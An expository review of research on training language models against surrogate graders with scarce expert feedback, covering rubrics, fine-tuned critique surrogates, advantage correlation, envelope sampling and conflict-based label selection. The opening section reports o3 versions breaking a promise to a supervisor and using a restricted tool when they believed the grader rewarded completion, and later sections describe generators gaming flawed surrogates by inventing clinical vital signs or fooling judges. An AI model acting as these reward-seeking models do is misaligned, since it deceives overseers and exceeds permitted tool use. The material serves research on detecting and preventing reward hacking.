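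Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a model that follows its grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore trained two copies of each model to hold opposite beliefs. One copy trained on invented articles and papers in which the grader rewards completing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other trained on documents that swapped the two preferences. If the copies behave differently, and each does what it believes its grader rewards, the model is reward-seeking.

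One study tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, although it needed the tool to finish the task. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 24% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the gap between them grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

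The same trend appeared in simpler tests of coding style, where the late versions sided more with the grader against users or developers. Beliefs about other authorities, such as a fictional EU regulation, had a much steadier effect. The strength of the trend varied between tests, and the evidence on how it develops comes from a single training run. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat for reward. Its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

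The result matters for anyone who plans to use experts to check a surrogate, though the study did not involve surrogates of expert ratings. A reward-seeking generator could behave well when it expects an expert to grade its output and differently otherwise. Developers can make this less likely by giving experts a random sample of ordinary outputs, with nothing in the prompts to show which ones an expert will read.

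## Training on stories and research plans with renewed expert feedback

Stopping training early limits the harm from a flawed surrogate, but the generator then misses what it could still have learned. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton instead repeatedly collected an expert's written feedback on the generator's latest outputs, updated the surrogate and continued training. A stronger language model stood in for the expert in both tasks, so they could also measure how much the generator would have gained if the expert had graded every output.

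### Two tasks and a yardstick

In the first task, Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, wrote 1,000-word stories on short topics. Claude Opus 4.1 acted as the expert. It critiqued each story, discussed what score the story deserved, and gave a score from 0 to 100. When it graded the same story repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points.

In the second task, Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. For each one, it planned the best first experiment that one researcher could finish in about a week. Claude Opus 4.5 acted as the expert and graded the plans. In each task, the surrogate started as a copy of the generator's model, so it had no advantage over the generator in size or knowledge.

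Ye and Benton first trained each generator directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 graded outputs. The average score rose by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. The performance gap recovered is the share of this gain that another method achieves:

gap recovered = (score after the method − score before) / (score after direct expert training − score before)

A method that raises story scores by 31 points recovers 31/39 of the gap, or about 80%. For plans, recovering 80% of the gap would mean raising scores by about 14 points.

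The denominator depends partly on judgement, because Ye and Benton decided by hand when to stop direct training. When it went on for longer, the generators collapsed into writing much the same thing every time. Opus graded one output at a time, so its scores could not reflect how similar the outputs were.

The gains on research plans were also measured only by Opus 4.5, since no researcher rated the plans. When Baig and colleagues asked models to choose between research proposals, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 both scored within the range expected from guessing. Grading an experiment plan is a different task, but that result is a reason to be cautious about Opus 4.5's grades.

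One simple method is to give the untrained surrogate the expert's grading instructions and use its scores as the reward for training the generator. The expert's scores for the generator's output rose at first but soon fell. The best checkpoint before the fall recovered 8% of the gap for stories (about 3 points) and 39% for plans (about 7 points). Finding that checkpoint required new expert grades every 50 to 100 training steps. Using the expert's feedback to rewrite the generator's instructions, without any training, recovered none of the gap for stories and 25% for plans.

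### Changing the surrogate's instructions

Ye and Benton first updated the surrogate by changing only its prompt, not its weights. At the start of each round, Opus graded a new batch of outputs. It then read ten outputs with both its own grades and the surrogate's, and wrote a rubric to bring the surrogate's grades closer to its own. For stories, the researchers generated 20 rubrics this way, tested each on 800 graded stories and kept the best three.

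The generator trained for 50 steps with the surrogate's average score under those rubrics as the reward, and Opus then graded 100 new outputs. If the average score from Opus had not fallen significantly, training continued for another 50 steps. Otherwise, a new round began with new rubrics.

For stories, this recovered up to 35% of the gap after four rounds, using about 3,000 expert gradings, roughly 50 times fewer than direct training. Almost all of the gain came by the end of the first update. For research plans, rubrics also recovered about 35%, using 30 times fewer gradings than direct training, but the untrained surrogate did just as well.

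Most of the 3,000 gradings were used to choose between rubrics and check for decline. Reading ten outputs and writing a rubric might take a human expert half a day. Grading 800 stories at ten minutes each would take 133 hours, so a developer with 100 expert hours would have to choose a rubric on much weaker evidence.

Showing the surrogate five complete gradings instead of a rubric worked poorly. Some of these prompts matched the expert well at first, but the generator over-optimised against them sooner. Giving each story topic its own graded examples helped, recovering about 35% of the gap with around 5,000 gradings. In one such run, though, the expert's score fell sharply near step 700, when the stories became extremely long and switched between languages. For plans, giving each proposal its own examples did not help.

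A possible reason is that models draw the wrong lessons from a few examples. When Baig and colleagues showed models some of the researchers' earlier preferences, some models got better at predicting new ones and others did not. The models' explanations often relied on simple cues, such as which techniques a researcher seemed to like.

### Fine-tuning the surrogate

Fine-tuning the surrogate worked much better. Ye and Benton trained it to reproduce the expert's whole grading, including the critique, the discussion of the score and the score. They first trained it on gradings of the original generator's outputs. Then, every few hundred steps, Opus graded outputs from the current generator, the surrogate was trained on those gradings, and the generator resumed training from where it had stopped.

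| Task | Gradings at the start | Steps between updates | New gradings per update | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 20,000 | 800 | 10,000 | 100% |
| Stories | 9,000 | 500 | 4,500 | about 80% |
| Stories | 3,000 | 500 | 1,500 | about 80% |
| Plans | 6,000 | 250 | 3,000 | 100% |
| Plans | 3,000 | 250 | 1,500 | 100% |

For stories, full recovery took about a third as many expert gradings as direct training, and 80% recovery took as little as a twentieth, or roughly 7,500. For plans, full recovery took about a tenth as many as direct training. Each training step in the story task used 64 stories. In the smallest run, the surrogate was updated every 500 steps, so between updates it scored 32,000 stories and the expert graded 1,500.

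These are large reductions from having the expert grade everything, but 7,500 gradings at ten minutes each would still take 1,250 hours. A human expert would also take longer to write a critique than to give a score. The experiment therefore does not show that renewed feedback works with a few hundred ratings.

Very small amounts of fine-tuning lowered Qwen's agreement with the expert below that of the untrained model. Agreement rose well above that level only after several passes over a larger set of gradings. The conceptual reasoning judge improved with only a few hundred ratings, but it was a larger model, it only had to produce a digit, and its training changed only a small adapter. Ye and Benton retrained all of Qwen's weights to imitate long critiques written by another model. Any of these differences could explain the contrasting results.

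They also tried a method that lets the surrogate keep its own style. The surrogate graded outputs with the expert's feedback in its prompt. They discarded gradings that mentioned the feedback, then trained the surrogate to write the remaining ones without the feedback in its prompt. With 3,000 gradings at the start and 1,500 per update, the method again recovered about 80% of the gap for stories.

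It worked equally well when the feedback contained no score. Experts might therefore only need to write comments, which would suit people who struggle to use a numerical scale consistently. However, human comments may be shorter and less systematic than Opus's.

Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and runs that differed only in their random seed could over-optimise at quite different points. They consider this variation small compared with the differences between methods. That is reasonable for the difference between 35% and 80%, but less convincing for smaller ones, such as 35% against 39% for plans, or for the apparent tie between the two smaller story runs. Those two runs fell short of full recovery mainly because training became unstable in later rounds, which different settings might have prevented.

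### New labels and fresh starts

Ye and Benton also tested whether the later updates had made the surrogate more robust. They trained the original Qwen generator separately against the surrogate from each of the first three rounds. Training against the first surrogate, which had seen only the original generator's stories, did not recover the full gap, but training against the second or third did. All three surrogates agreed with the expert about equally well at the beginning, and the later two agreed more than the first only after several hundred steps.

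The later surrogates had trained on more gradings as well as newer ones. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, help to separate the effect of quantity from that of recency. They ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter generator and 70-million-parameter surrogates. In place of human raters, a 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied preferences on 1,000 prompts in each round.

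New labels helped even when the amount of training data stayed the same. In one version, the surrogate trained only on the latest round's comparisons, and the fourth round still went much better than the first. Once the generator had moved far from the original, true reward fell below zero in the first round but stayed positive in the fourth. Training on the comparisons from all rounds worked even better. For most methods the gains shrank after three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after four.

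Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by restarting from the original generator in every round. When they continued from the previous round's generator, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, although the surrogate kept receiving new labels. They repeated most of their experiments with eight random seeds, so their results are less exposed to chance than Ye and Benton's, but they used only tiny models.

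Ye and Benton kept training the same generators from round to round and still recovered most or all of the gap, probably because the fine-tuned surrogates stayed reliable until each update. They too found over-optimisation hard to reverse, so they included a check every 50 steps in their runs with rubrics. When expert time is the main expense, restarting the generator each round is a sensible default, since it requires only more computation and the expert's earlier labels remain useful for the surrogate.

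### Critiques and bare scores

Most surrogates of expert ratings train on scores alone. Ye and Benton built such a surrogate for the story task, with a final layer that outputs a number, and trained it with the Huber loss. They gave it as many gradings as the largest run in the table, but without the critiques. The generator over-optimised against it within 200 steps in every round.

Each update restored the surrogate's agreement with the expert on current stories, but then the agreement and the expert's score dropped again. In 200 steps the generator wrote 12,800 stories, fewer than the 20,000 scores the surrogate had started with. The surrogate trained on full critiques could be used for 800 steps between updates.

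One explanation is that critiques contain more information. A score of 40 does not show whether the expert disliked the plot or the clichés, whereas a critique identifies the fault. Another is that writing an assessment before scoring makes the surrogate apply its criteria to each new story, including unusual ones. The score-only surrogate may also have had poor training settings, because Ye and Benton copied them from the other surrogate. They did not test these explanations separately.

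*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the first two. Their stand-in expert was gpt-oss-120b, which reasoned in text before scoring an answer from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 of its scores, then used each judge as the reward for three generators. Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha between the judge and the stand-in expert, measured before any generator trained on the judge's scores.

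| What the judge learned from | Judge's size (parameters) | Writes reasoning first | Agreement | Expert's score during fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 14 billion | No | 0.88 | Rose, then fell |
| Scores, with the expert's rubric for each prompt | 14 billion | No | 0.90 | Rose, then fell |
| Scores | 8 billion | Yes | 0.86 | Rose, then fell |
| Scores and the expert's reasoning | 4 billion | Yes | 0.86 | Kept rising |
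| Scores and the expert's reasoning | 8 billion | Yes | 0.89 | Kept rising |

Only judges trained on the expert's own reasoning worked. One of the other judges wrote out reasoning it had developed from scores alone, and another had rubrics describing the expert's criteria. Both failed, even though the judge with rubrics had the highest agreement of the five. Judges trained on reasoning traces of about 40 or 200 tokens did worse than one trained on traces of nearly 1,000.

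But the high scores were misleading, because the generators earned them with outputs that fooled the stand-in expert. A surrogate that imitates an expert closely enough can apparently reproduce the expert's blind spots. Liu and colleagues discovered the problem by reading the outputs, so human checks are still necessary even with a faithful surrogate.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a case where reasoning made the reward worse. In place of an expert, they used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on Reddit users' votes on stories. It chose the better of two stories without explaining why, and they trained smaller judges to predict its choices. Some judges answered directly, and others reasoned first and were rewarded only for choosing correctly.

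The reasoning judges were more accurate than the direct judges at every size, but story writers trained with direct judges reached a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. Their average lead was 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about two thirds of comparisons. By the end of training, the writers had fallen an average of 130 points below their peak with reasoning judges and 60 points with direct judges.

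More training could also make a reasoning judge a worse reward. In one test, a version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better writer than a later version with 82.3%.

This ranking depends heavily on the stand-in expert, which also answered directly and may have favored the same kinds of stories as the direct judges. When Raychev and colleagues had another, larger Qwen3 model compare the stories, it chose those written for the direct judges in only 42 of 80 cases. In one setting, 94% of the stories written for a direct judge began with the same line. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, not only in whether they reasoned.

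Raychev and colleagues' stand-in expert wrote no reasoning, so none of their judges had seen an expert's reasoning. Their result therefore fits the failure of self-taught reasoning in the gpt-oss experiments and does not contradict Ye and Benton. Together, the three studies are evidence for asking experts for their reasons as well as their scores.

The advice is less certain for human experts. A language model writes its critique before its score, so the critique can influence the score directly, but a person may decide on a score first and then write a justification that leaves out their real reasons. A developer could check whether comments help by fitting one surrogate to an expert's scores and another to the same expert's scores and comments. The expert would then rate the outputs each surrogate scored highest, without knowing which surrogate had selected them.

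### Predicting the gain from training

Ye and Benton chose their rubrics by advantage correlation. An output's advantage is its score minus the average score of the outputs for the same prompt. If the surrogate's advantages correlate positively with the expert's, a small training step should raise the expert's average score.

The derivation starts with the generator's average expert score on one prompt, J = Σ π(y) R(y), where π(y) is the probability of output y and R(y) is the expert's score. As an approximation, a training step changes each output's probability in proportion to the surrogate's advantage A_s:

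Δπ(y) ≈ η π(y) A_s(y)

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The change in the expert's average is then

ΔJ ≈ η Σ π(y) A_s(y) R(y) = η E[A_s R] = η E[A_s A_e]

The surrogate's advantages average zero, so E[A_s R] doesn't change when R is replaced with the expert's advantage A_e, which is R minus a constant. The result, E[A_s A_e], is the covariance of the two sets of scores. It equals their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, so it has the same sign as the correlation.

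Suppose the generator is equally likely to write any of four stories on a topic:

| Story | Surrogate's score | Expert's score | Surrogate's advantage | Expert's advantage | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 62 | +15 | +7 | 105 |
| B | 60 | 66 | +5 | +11 | 55 |
| C | 50 | 48 | −5 | −7 | 35 |
| D | 40 | 44 | −15 | −11 | 165 |

The products average 90, and the correlation is 0.87. With η = 0.01, training changes the probabilities from 25% each to 28.75%, 26.25%, 23.75% and 21.25%. The expert's average score rises from 55 to 55.9, a gain of 0.01 × 90, even though the surrogate ranks A and B in the wrong order.

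The calculation applies only to a small step and to the generator's current outputs. As the generator changes, it produces stories on which the surrogate and the expert agree less. Ye and Benton found that the correlation between the two fell during training, and fell faster with surrogates that were easier to over-optimise against.

Rare outputs cause another problem. Suppose one story in 500 rambles on until it reaches the length limit, and the surrogate gives it a high score. Such stories hardly affect the correlation, but training can make them common within a few hundred steps. The formula treats each story's probability separately, whereas a real training step that makes one rambling story more likely also raises the probability of similar ones.

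Excessive length, incoherence and invented facts caused sudden collapses in Ye and Benton's runs. Their predictions of the expert's score were too optimistic even when they used the network's actual gradients, which account for effects on similar stories. At step 560 of one run, the score fell much more than they had predicted from the gradients. In later rounds with rubrics, the expert's score sometimes fell while the correlation was still positive.

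The correlation was most useful for comparing surrogates of the same kind. Rubrics with a higher initial correlation usually led to larger gains, but prompts with graded examples could start with a high correlation and still fail quickly.

Measuring the correlation precisely took about 1,000 expert gradings. If the true correlation is 0.5, estimating it from 16 stories on one topic gives a standard error of about 0.19. Averaging over 50 topics, or 800 stories, reduces the error to about 0.03. With four topics, or 64 stories, it is about 0.10, as large as the typical variation Ye and Benton saw between prompts. The real error is somewhat larger because the correlation also differs from topic to topic. A developer with a few hundred ratings can therefore detect a surrogate that disagrees badly with the expert, but will struggle to choose between two reasonable ones.

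### Choosing outputs for feedback

Ye and Benton usually picked the outputs for expert feedback at random. They also tried two ways of finding more informative outputs among about 100 candidates. One selected the outputs whose scores varied most, relative to their average, when the surrogate graded each one ten times. The other selected the outputs on which the surrogate's advantage differed most from the expert's, which required the expert to grade every candidate first.

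Neither method produced prompts that agreed better with the expert than randomly selected gradings did, at the start or after 350 steps of training. Two prompts based on the same gradings differed more from each other than the selection methods did on average, so the test could easily have missed a small benefit. The test also covered only rubrics and prompts with examples, which can use five or ten gradings at a time. Selection could matter more when a surrogate trains on hundreds or thousands of gradings, but Ye and Benton did not test that.

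## Choosing which clinical notes the expert should rate

Ye and Benton could collect thousands of gradings, but a developer with only a few can easily miss a rare kind of output that the surrogate badly overrates. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) explains why fine-tuning makes such outputs common and proposes a way to find them beforehand. In the paper's main experiment, the surrogate scored clinical notes for completeness and gave full marks to a note with vital signs that nobody had mentioned during the visit.

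### How training multiplies a rare error

Let π(x) be the probability that the original generator writes output x, f(x) the reward for that output, and μ the fine-tuned generator. Training with a KL penalty looks for the μ that maximises

Σ μ(x) f(x) − (1/β) Σ μ(x) ln(μ(x)/π(x))

Here β is the optimisation pressure. It is the reciprocal of the penalty coefficient, which the earlier cases called β, so a coefficient of 0.1 is a pressure of 10. The solution that Rafailov and colleagues used to derive DPO then becomes the following, where Z makes the probabilities sum to one:

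π_f(x) = π(x) exp(βf(x)) / Z

To prove it, solve this for f(x) and substitute the result, which turns the objective into

(1/β) ln Z − (1/β) KL(μ ‖ π_f)

The first term does not depend on μ. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when μ equals π_f, so π_f is the best generator. Statisticians call π_f an exponential tilt of the original generator. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the original generator as a prior belief and the exponential of the reward as evidence that updates it. Without the penalty, the best generator would produce only the highest-scoring output, even if the reward were perfect.

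Suppose 3% of the generator's outputs are bad. The expert scores them −1, the surrogate scores them +1, and both score all other outputs 0. At a pressure of 4, training on the surrogate multiplies the weight of the bad outputs by e⁴, or about 55. Their weight rises from 0.03 to 1.64 while the weight of the other outputs stays at 0.97, so the bad outputs' share becomes 1.64/2.61, or 63%. Training on the expert's scores would multiply their weight by e⁻⁴ and reduce their share to about 0.06%.

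| Pressure | Bad outputs after training on the surrogate | Bad outputs after training on the expert's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 19% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 63% | 0.06% |
| 8 | 99% | 0.001% |

Before training, this surrogate looks accurate. It agrees with the expert on 97% of outputs, and its average score is only 0.06 too high. If the expert rates eight randomly chosen outputs, there is a 78% chance that none of them is bad.

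Because the exponential grows quickly, errors among high-scoring outputs cause most of the harm. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for the effect of these errors when true rewards are evenly distributed between 0 and 1. At a pressure of 10, a perfect surrogate produces an average true reward of 0.90. By the formula, a surrogate that ranks the worse half of outputs in reverse order still produces 0.90, but one that reverses the better half produces 0.60.

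Their remedy uses stronger models instead of experts. GPT-4.1 compared excellent responses from those models and added whatever distinguished them to the rubric. On health questions, this raised the fine-tuned generator's win rate against a fixed opponent from 21.7% to 34.4%, with GPT-4.1 also acting as the final judge. But excellent responses may not contain the mistakes the generator tends to make, so a rubric based on them could easily omit a rule against inventing vital signs.

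### Error and coverage

Dandapanthula and colleagues measure the harm from a flawed surrogate as regret. This is how much worse the generator does after training on the corrected surrogate than it would have done after training on the expert's own scores, counting both the expert's average score and the KL penalty. They prove that

regret ≤ (β/2) × coverage factor × remaining error

The remaining error is the variance of the difference between the corrected surrogate's scores and the expert's, across the distribution from which the labelled outputs are drawn. A constant difference does not affect the variance, which is appropriate because adding the same amount to every score does not change what the generator learns.

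The coverage factor measures how well the labelled sample represents the outputs that training could produce. For each output, the relevant ratio is the probability that a trained generator would write it divided by the probability that the sample would include it. The factor is the largest such ratio across all outputs and across generators trained on the corrected surrogate, on the expert's scores, or on any weighted average of the two.

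In the worked example, bad outputs make up 3% of an ordinary sample but 63% of what the generator writes after training on the surrogate, a ratio of 21. If half the labelled outputs were bad, this ratio could be at most about 2. With the same remaining error, the upper bound on regret would then be about ten times smaller.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) improves coverage without new labels by retraining the surrogate on the old comparisons, with more weight on outputs that the current generator produces more often than the original did. In the worked example, applying this method to single ratings would give a bad output 21 times its usual weight and a good one about 0.4 times. The method beat standard training for both summaries and chatbot answers. But with only a few labels, the sample may contain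 no bad outputs to reweight.

### Envelope sampling

The coverage factor depends on the expert's scores, which the developer does not have. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore assume that the expert's scores and the corrected surrogate's scores lie within a certain distance of the original surrogate's. For each output, they compute the highest probability it could have after training on any reward within that distance. They then rescale these maximum probabilities to sum to one, which gives the envelope distribution. A 1987 theorem by Yuri Shtarkov implies that sampling from this distribution gives the smallest worst-case coverage factor.

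To sample from the envelope, the developer first trains a copy of the generator on the uncorrected surrogate. This copy already writes more of whatever the surrogate overrates. The developer then draws outputs from it and discards some of its favourites, which gives extra weight to the less likely ones. For long texts, an output that the copy writes with probability s stays in the sample with probability

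1 / (1 − s + s·exp(βS))

The number S limits how much the surrogate's error can differ between two outputs. It also sets a soft probability threshold for keeping an output in the sample. An output with probability exp(−βS) has about an even chance of staying, one ten times as likely has a 9% chance, and one a tenth as likely has a 91% chance. A text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so longer texts are usually less likely. The method therefore probably favours long outputs as well as unusual ones.

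The developer usually cannot check the assumption that the surrogate is close to the truth. Dandapanthula and colleagues suggest setting the distance from the typical gap between the surrogate and the expert on the copy's outputs, but estimating that gap also requires expert ratings. The proof shows only that the envelope minimises an upper limit on regret. The actual regret depends on how well the developer uses the labels to correct the surrogate.

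A simple model shows how many labels envelope sampling could save. It has one good output and K bad ones, and the bad ones have a total probability of ε. The surrogate overrates every bad output, and each label corrects its score only for the output labeled. Finding every bad output takes on the order of (K/ε) ln K labels with ordinary sampling and K ln K with envelope sampling. No sampling method can improve on K ln K by more than a constant factor. With 20 bad outputs and ε at 3%, ordinary sampling would need about 2,400 labels on average, while envelope sampling would need about 76 if the envelope gave all 21 outputs the same probability.

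Real corrections can generalize much further, since correcting one invented blood pressure can lead to a rule against all invented measurements. Envelope sampling also uses labels on rare outputs that turn out to be harmless. In simulations with four bad outputs, removing 90% of the regret took up to 16 labels with one good output and up to 64 with thirteen.

### Eight notes and a rewritten rubric

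In the clinical experiment, the generator, Qwen3-4B, wrote notes from transcripts of doctor-patient conversations. The surrogate was Qwen3-8B with a rubric that gave 0 to 2 points for each of nine parts of a note, such as the examination, the plan and the vital signs. GPT-5.6 Terra stood in for the physicians, scoring each note's quality from 0 to 1 and counting invented vital signs.

In one conversation, the doctor said only that the patient's vital signs looked completely normal. The note listed a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72, and exact figures for breathing, temperature and oxygen. The surrogate gave the note 18 out of 18. GPT-5.6 Terra gave it 0.5 and counted six invented values, with the blood pressure reading counted as two.

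Before fine-tuning, one of 64 test notes, or 1.6%, contained three or more invented vital signs. At that rate, a random sample of eight notes would include no such note 88% of the time.

The researchers compared two ways of choosing eight notes to label. They took one set from the original generator and the other from a copy trained for 64 updates with the uncorrected surrogate as the reward and the envelope's threshold set to keep about 80% of its notes. For each set, GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts, the notes and both models' assessments, then rewrote the surrogate's rubric to fix the disagreements. The researchers used each new rubric to rank the same pool of 256 notes from the original generator, then used DPO to fine-tune the generator on 32 preference pairs from that pool. They repeated the whole procedure three times.

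| Updates | Three or more invented vital signs: ordinary / envelope | Quality: ordinary / envelope | Original surrogate's score: ordinary / envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 0.651 | 0.830 |
| 32 | 0.5% / 0.5% | 0.663 / 0.659 | 0.839 / 0.831 |
| 64 | 15.1% / 2.1% | 0.589 / 0.666 | 0.860 / 0.846 |
| 128 | 19.8% / 1.0% | 0.563 / 0.658 | 0.875 / 0.852 |

With ordinary samples, the completeness score kept rising while the notes got worse. Envelope samples prevented this decline. At 128 updates, the difference in quality between the two was 0.095 (95% interval 0.049 to 0.150). The size of the difference in invented vital signs is much less certain, because one of the three runs with ordinary samples produced 26 of the 38 notes that had them.

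However, envelope sampling did not clearly improve the notes, whose quality rose only from 0.651 to 0.658. A developer who knew to stop after 32 updates would also have avoided the harm with either set of labels.

The rubrics published from one run suggest why the results differed. The rubric based on ordinary notes included an instruction not to credit invented vital signs. But a false claim generally limited that part of the note to 1 point, while a note that listed no vital signs scored 0 even if the doctor had mentioned none, so inventing them could still earn a point. The rubric based on envelope notes gave 0 points for a set of invented numbers and did not penalize a note for leaving out information that was missing from the transcript.

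A test with older models gave similar results. Qwen2.5 models served as the generator and surrogate, and Claude Opus 4.8 replaced both GPT models. Training on the uncorrected surrogate raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 0.8% to 22.1%. The share was 17.4% with a rubric based on ordinary notes and 0.2% with one based on envelope notes. Each figure comes from 1,600 notes but only one training run.

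### A model in place of physicians

No physician rated the notes in either test. Other studies have found mixed results on how well language models can replace physicians as judges. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in health care, cites a small GPT model whose scores for clinical summaries agreed closely with clinicians' (intraclass correlation 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). The model took 22 seconds per summary, while a physician took about ten minutes.

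Judging medical decisions seems harder. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared eight models with physicians on five clinical tasks, and none matched the agreement between physicians on all five. On one set of diagnostic cases, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 agreed with physicians 28–30% of the time, while physicians agreed with each other 67% of the time. Models can also be too lenient. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four models judged whether 50 medical answers expressed appropriate uncertainty, and all four approved more answers than the stricter of two clinicians.

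Checking whether a blood pressure appears in a transcript takes little medical judgement, so the result on invented vital signs is probably reliable. The quality scores need more caution because GPT-5.6 Terra also supplied the assessments used to rewrite the rubrics, and anything it tends to miss could affect both training and evaluation.

### Rating the trained copy's outputs directly

Envelope sampling differs from ordinary sampling in two ways, because the notes come from the trained copy and the method then favours the copy's less likely notes. To separate these effects, the researchers also labelled eight notes drawn directly from the copy, without the extra weighting. These are the results after 64 updates:

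| Source of the labelled notes | Quality | Notes with three or more invented vital signs, of 192 | Unsupported claims per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0.589 | 29 | 6.7 |
| Trained copy | 0.680 | 1 | 3.6 |
| Envelope | 0.666 | 4 | 4.6 |

The simpler method did at least as well. Across the three runs, 17 of the 24 labelled notes were the same for both methods, so the weighting could make little difference. Most of the benefit evidently came from using the trained copy.

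The weighting can help when the surrogate overrates several kinds of output by different amounts. In one simulation, the surrogate gave four bad outputs rewards of 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. The trained copy almost always wrote the first, so labels on its outputs corrected only one of the four errors. Regret was about 4.0 without labels and stayed above 3.4 with these labels. With 64 envelope labels, it fell below 0.2.

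Repeated rounds of feedback could also find these errors, because correcting one would let the next become common, but each round would need another training run. The trained copy's samples seldom reveal when the surrogate underrates good outputs that the original generator often writes, because training makes those outputs rare. Ordinary samples from the original generator do reveal this mistake.

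For most projects, a sensible first step is to fine-tune a temporary copy of the generator with the surrogate as the reward, then have the expert rate some notes from both the copy and the original. Twenty notes at ten minutes each would take three hours and twenty minutes. These ratings are for finding errors and do not replace the random test sample.

### A judge that rewards agreement

Dandapanthula and colleagues also tested the sampling methods on a task where they could calculate the effect of training exactly. Qwen3.8-27B answered 58 trivia questions, each after a user had tentatively suggested a wrong answer. It could choose only between the correct answer and the user's. The prompt included a fact supporting the correct answer, so the model chose wrongly just 3.1% of the time.

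The surrogate was the same model, instructed to reward agreement with the user. The true reward was 0 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so no expert was needed. Each label replaced the surrogate's score for one answer with the true reward. At a pressure of 4, training on the original surrogate would raise the error rate to 37.7%.

| Source of the labelled answers | Error after 64 labels | Error after 256 labels |
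|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 37.4% | 33.5% |
| Generator trained on the surrogate | 22.7% | 4.8% |
| Envelope | 20.3% | 2.1% |

Ordinary samples were almost all correct answers, which the surrogate did not overrate. About half the envelope samples were wrong answers. Labeling all 116 answers at least once took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the original generator. Correcting all the scores would reduce the error to 0.06%, the same as in the worked example.

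The test isolates the effect of sampling, but the task is artificial, because a developer who can list every possible answer could label all 116. The researchers also measured the error on the questions they had labelled, so the result does not show that the corrections would carry over to new ones. In the clinical experiment, the new rubrics did carry over to different conversations.

### Sending conflicts to the expert

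A developer can also look for likely errors without training a copy first. *Targeting Misalignment* (Liu, Khajavi et al., 2025) looks for answers that the generator rarely writes but the surrogate scores highly, and answers that the generator often writes but the surrogate scores poorly. In both cases, the surrogate's score either reflects useful information or is wrong. Since it is hard to tell which, all of these answers go to the expert.

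They sample eight answers to each prompt and put the surrogate's scores and the answers' log-probabilities on a common scale by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. The conflict score is the size of the difference:

conflict = | (r − r̄)/s_r − (ln π − m)/s_π |

Here r is the surrogate's score, with average r̄ and standard deviation s_r, and m and s_π are the average and standard deviation of the log-probabilities. If an answer's surrogate score is 1.5 standard deviations above average and its log-probability is 1 standard deviation below average, its conflict score is 2.5. The expert receives all eight answers to a prompt if their average conflict score is high and the generator and surrogate rank them differently.

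Reward models and GPT-4o played the expert in the experiments. The generator had 6.9 billion parameters and the surrogate 1 billion, and Liu and colleagues trained them on mostly different data so that each lacked some of the other's knowledge. After one round of feedback from the reward models, the fine-tuned generators received these scores in the best settings:

| Answers sent for labelling | Helpfulness (higher is better) | Harmfulness (lower is better) |
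|---|---|---|
| None | −2.32 | 3.92 |
| Random selection | 1.03 | −0.64 |
| Highest conflict | 3.36 | −2.90 |

Conflict-based selection clearly beat random selection of the same size. Liu and colleagues also found that a stricter conflict threshold gave better final results with fewer labels, which they attribute to more useful choices. But random selection generally improved too when it was cut to the same number of labels, so something else must have contributed. They did not limit the number of labels, so the study does not show how well the method works with only eight.

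Conflict-based selection draws its candidates from the original generator, which rarely produces the most dangerous outputs. This is less of a problem than with random selection, because generating and scoring many candidates takes little compute. At the original rate of 1.6%, eight notes for each of 1,000 conversations would include about 128 with three or more invented vital signs. But the expert would see these notes only if they had high conflict scores, and the generator may not give such notes low probabilities. Long answers also tend to have low log-probabilities, so the conflict score may select high-scoring answers partly because they are long. Neither study tested the other's method.

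*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to try simple methods first. The researchers fine-tuned generators with up to 7 billion parameters on preferences from reward models and GPT-5 models, collecting new preferences throughout training. One version chose prompts on which the generator was uncertain, then pairs of answers with very different implied rewards. Another chose pairs at random. The selective version was no better at producing preferred answers, and each round took about 20 times as long. It did help the smallest Gemma model, which sometimes lost much of its general ability with random selection.

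These results are compatible with the clinical experiment. Oh and colleagues drew every candidate from the generator as it trained, so even random selection could include outputs that training had made more common. Unweighted notes from the trained copy had the same advantage in the clinical experiment, and favouring the less likely notes brought no measurable further benefit.
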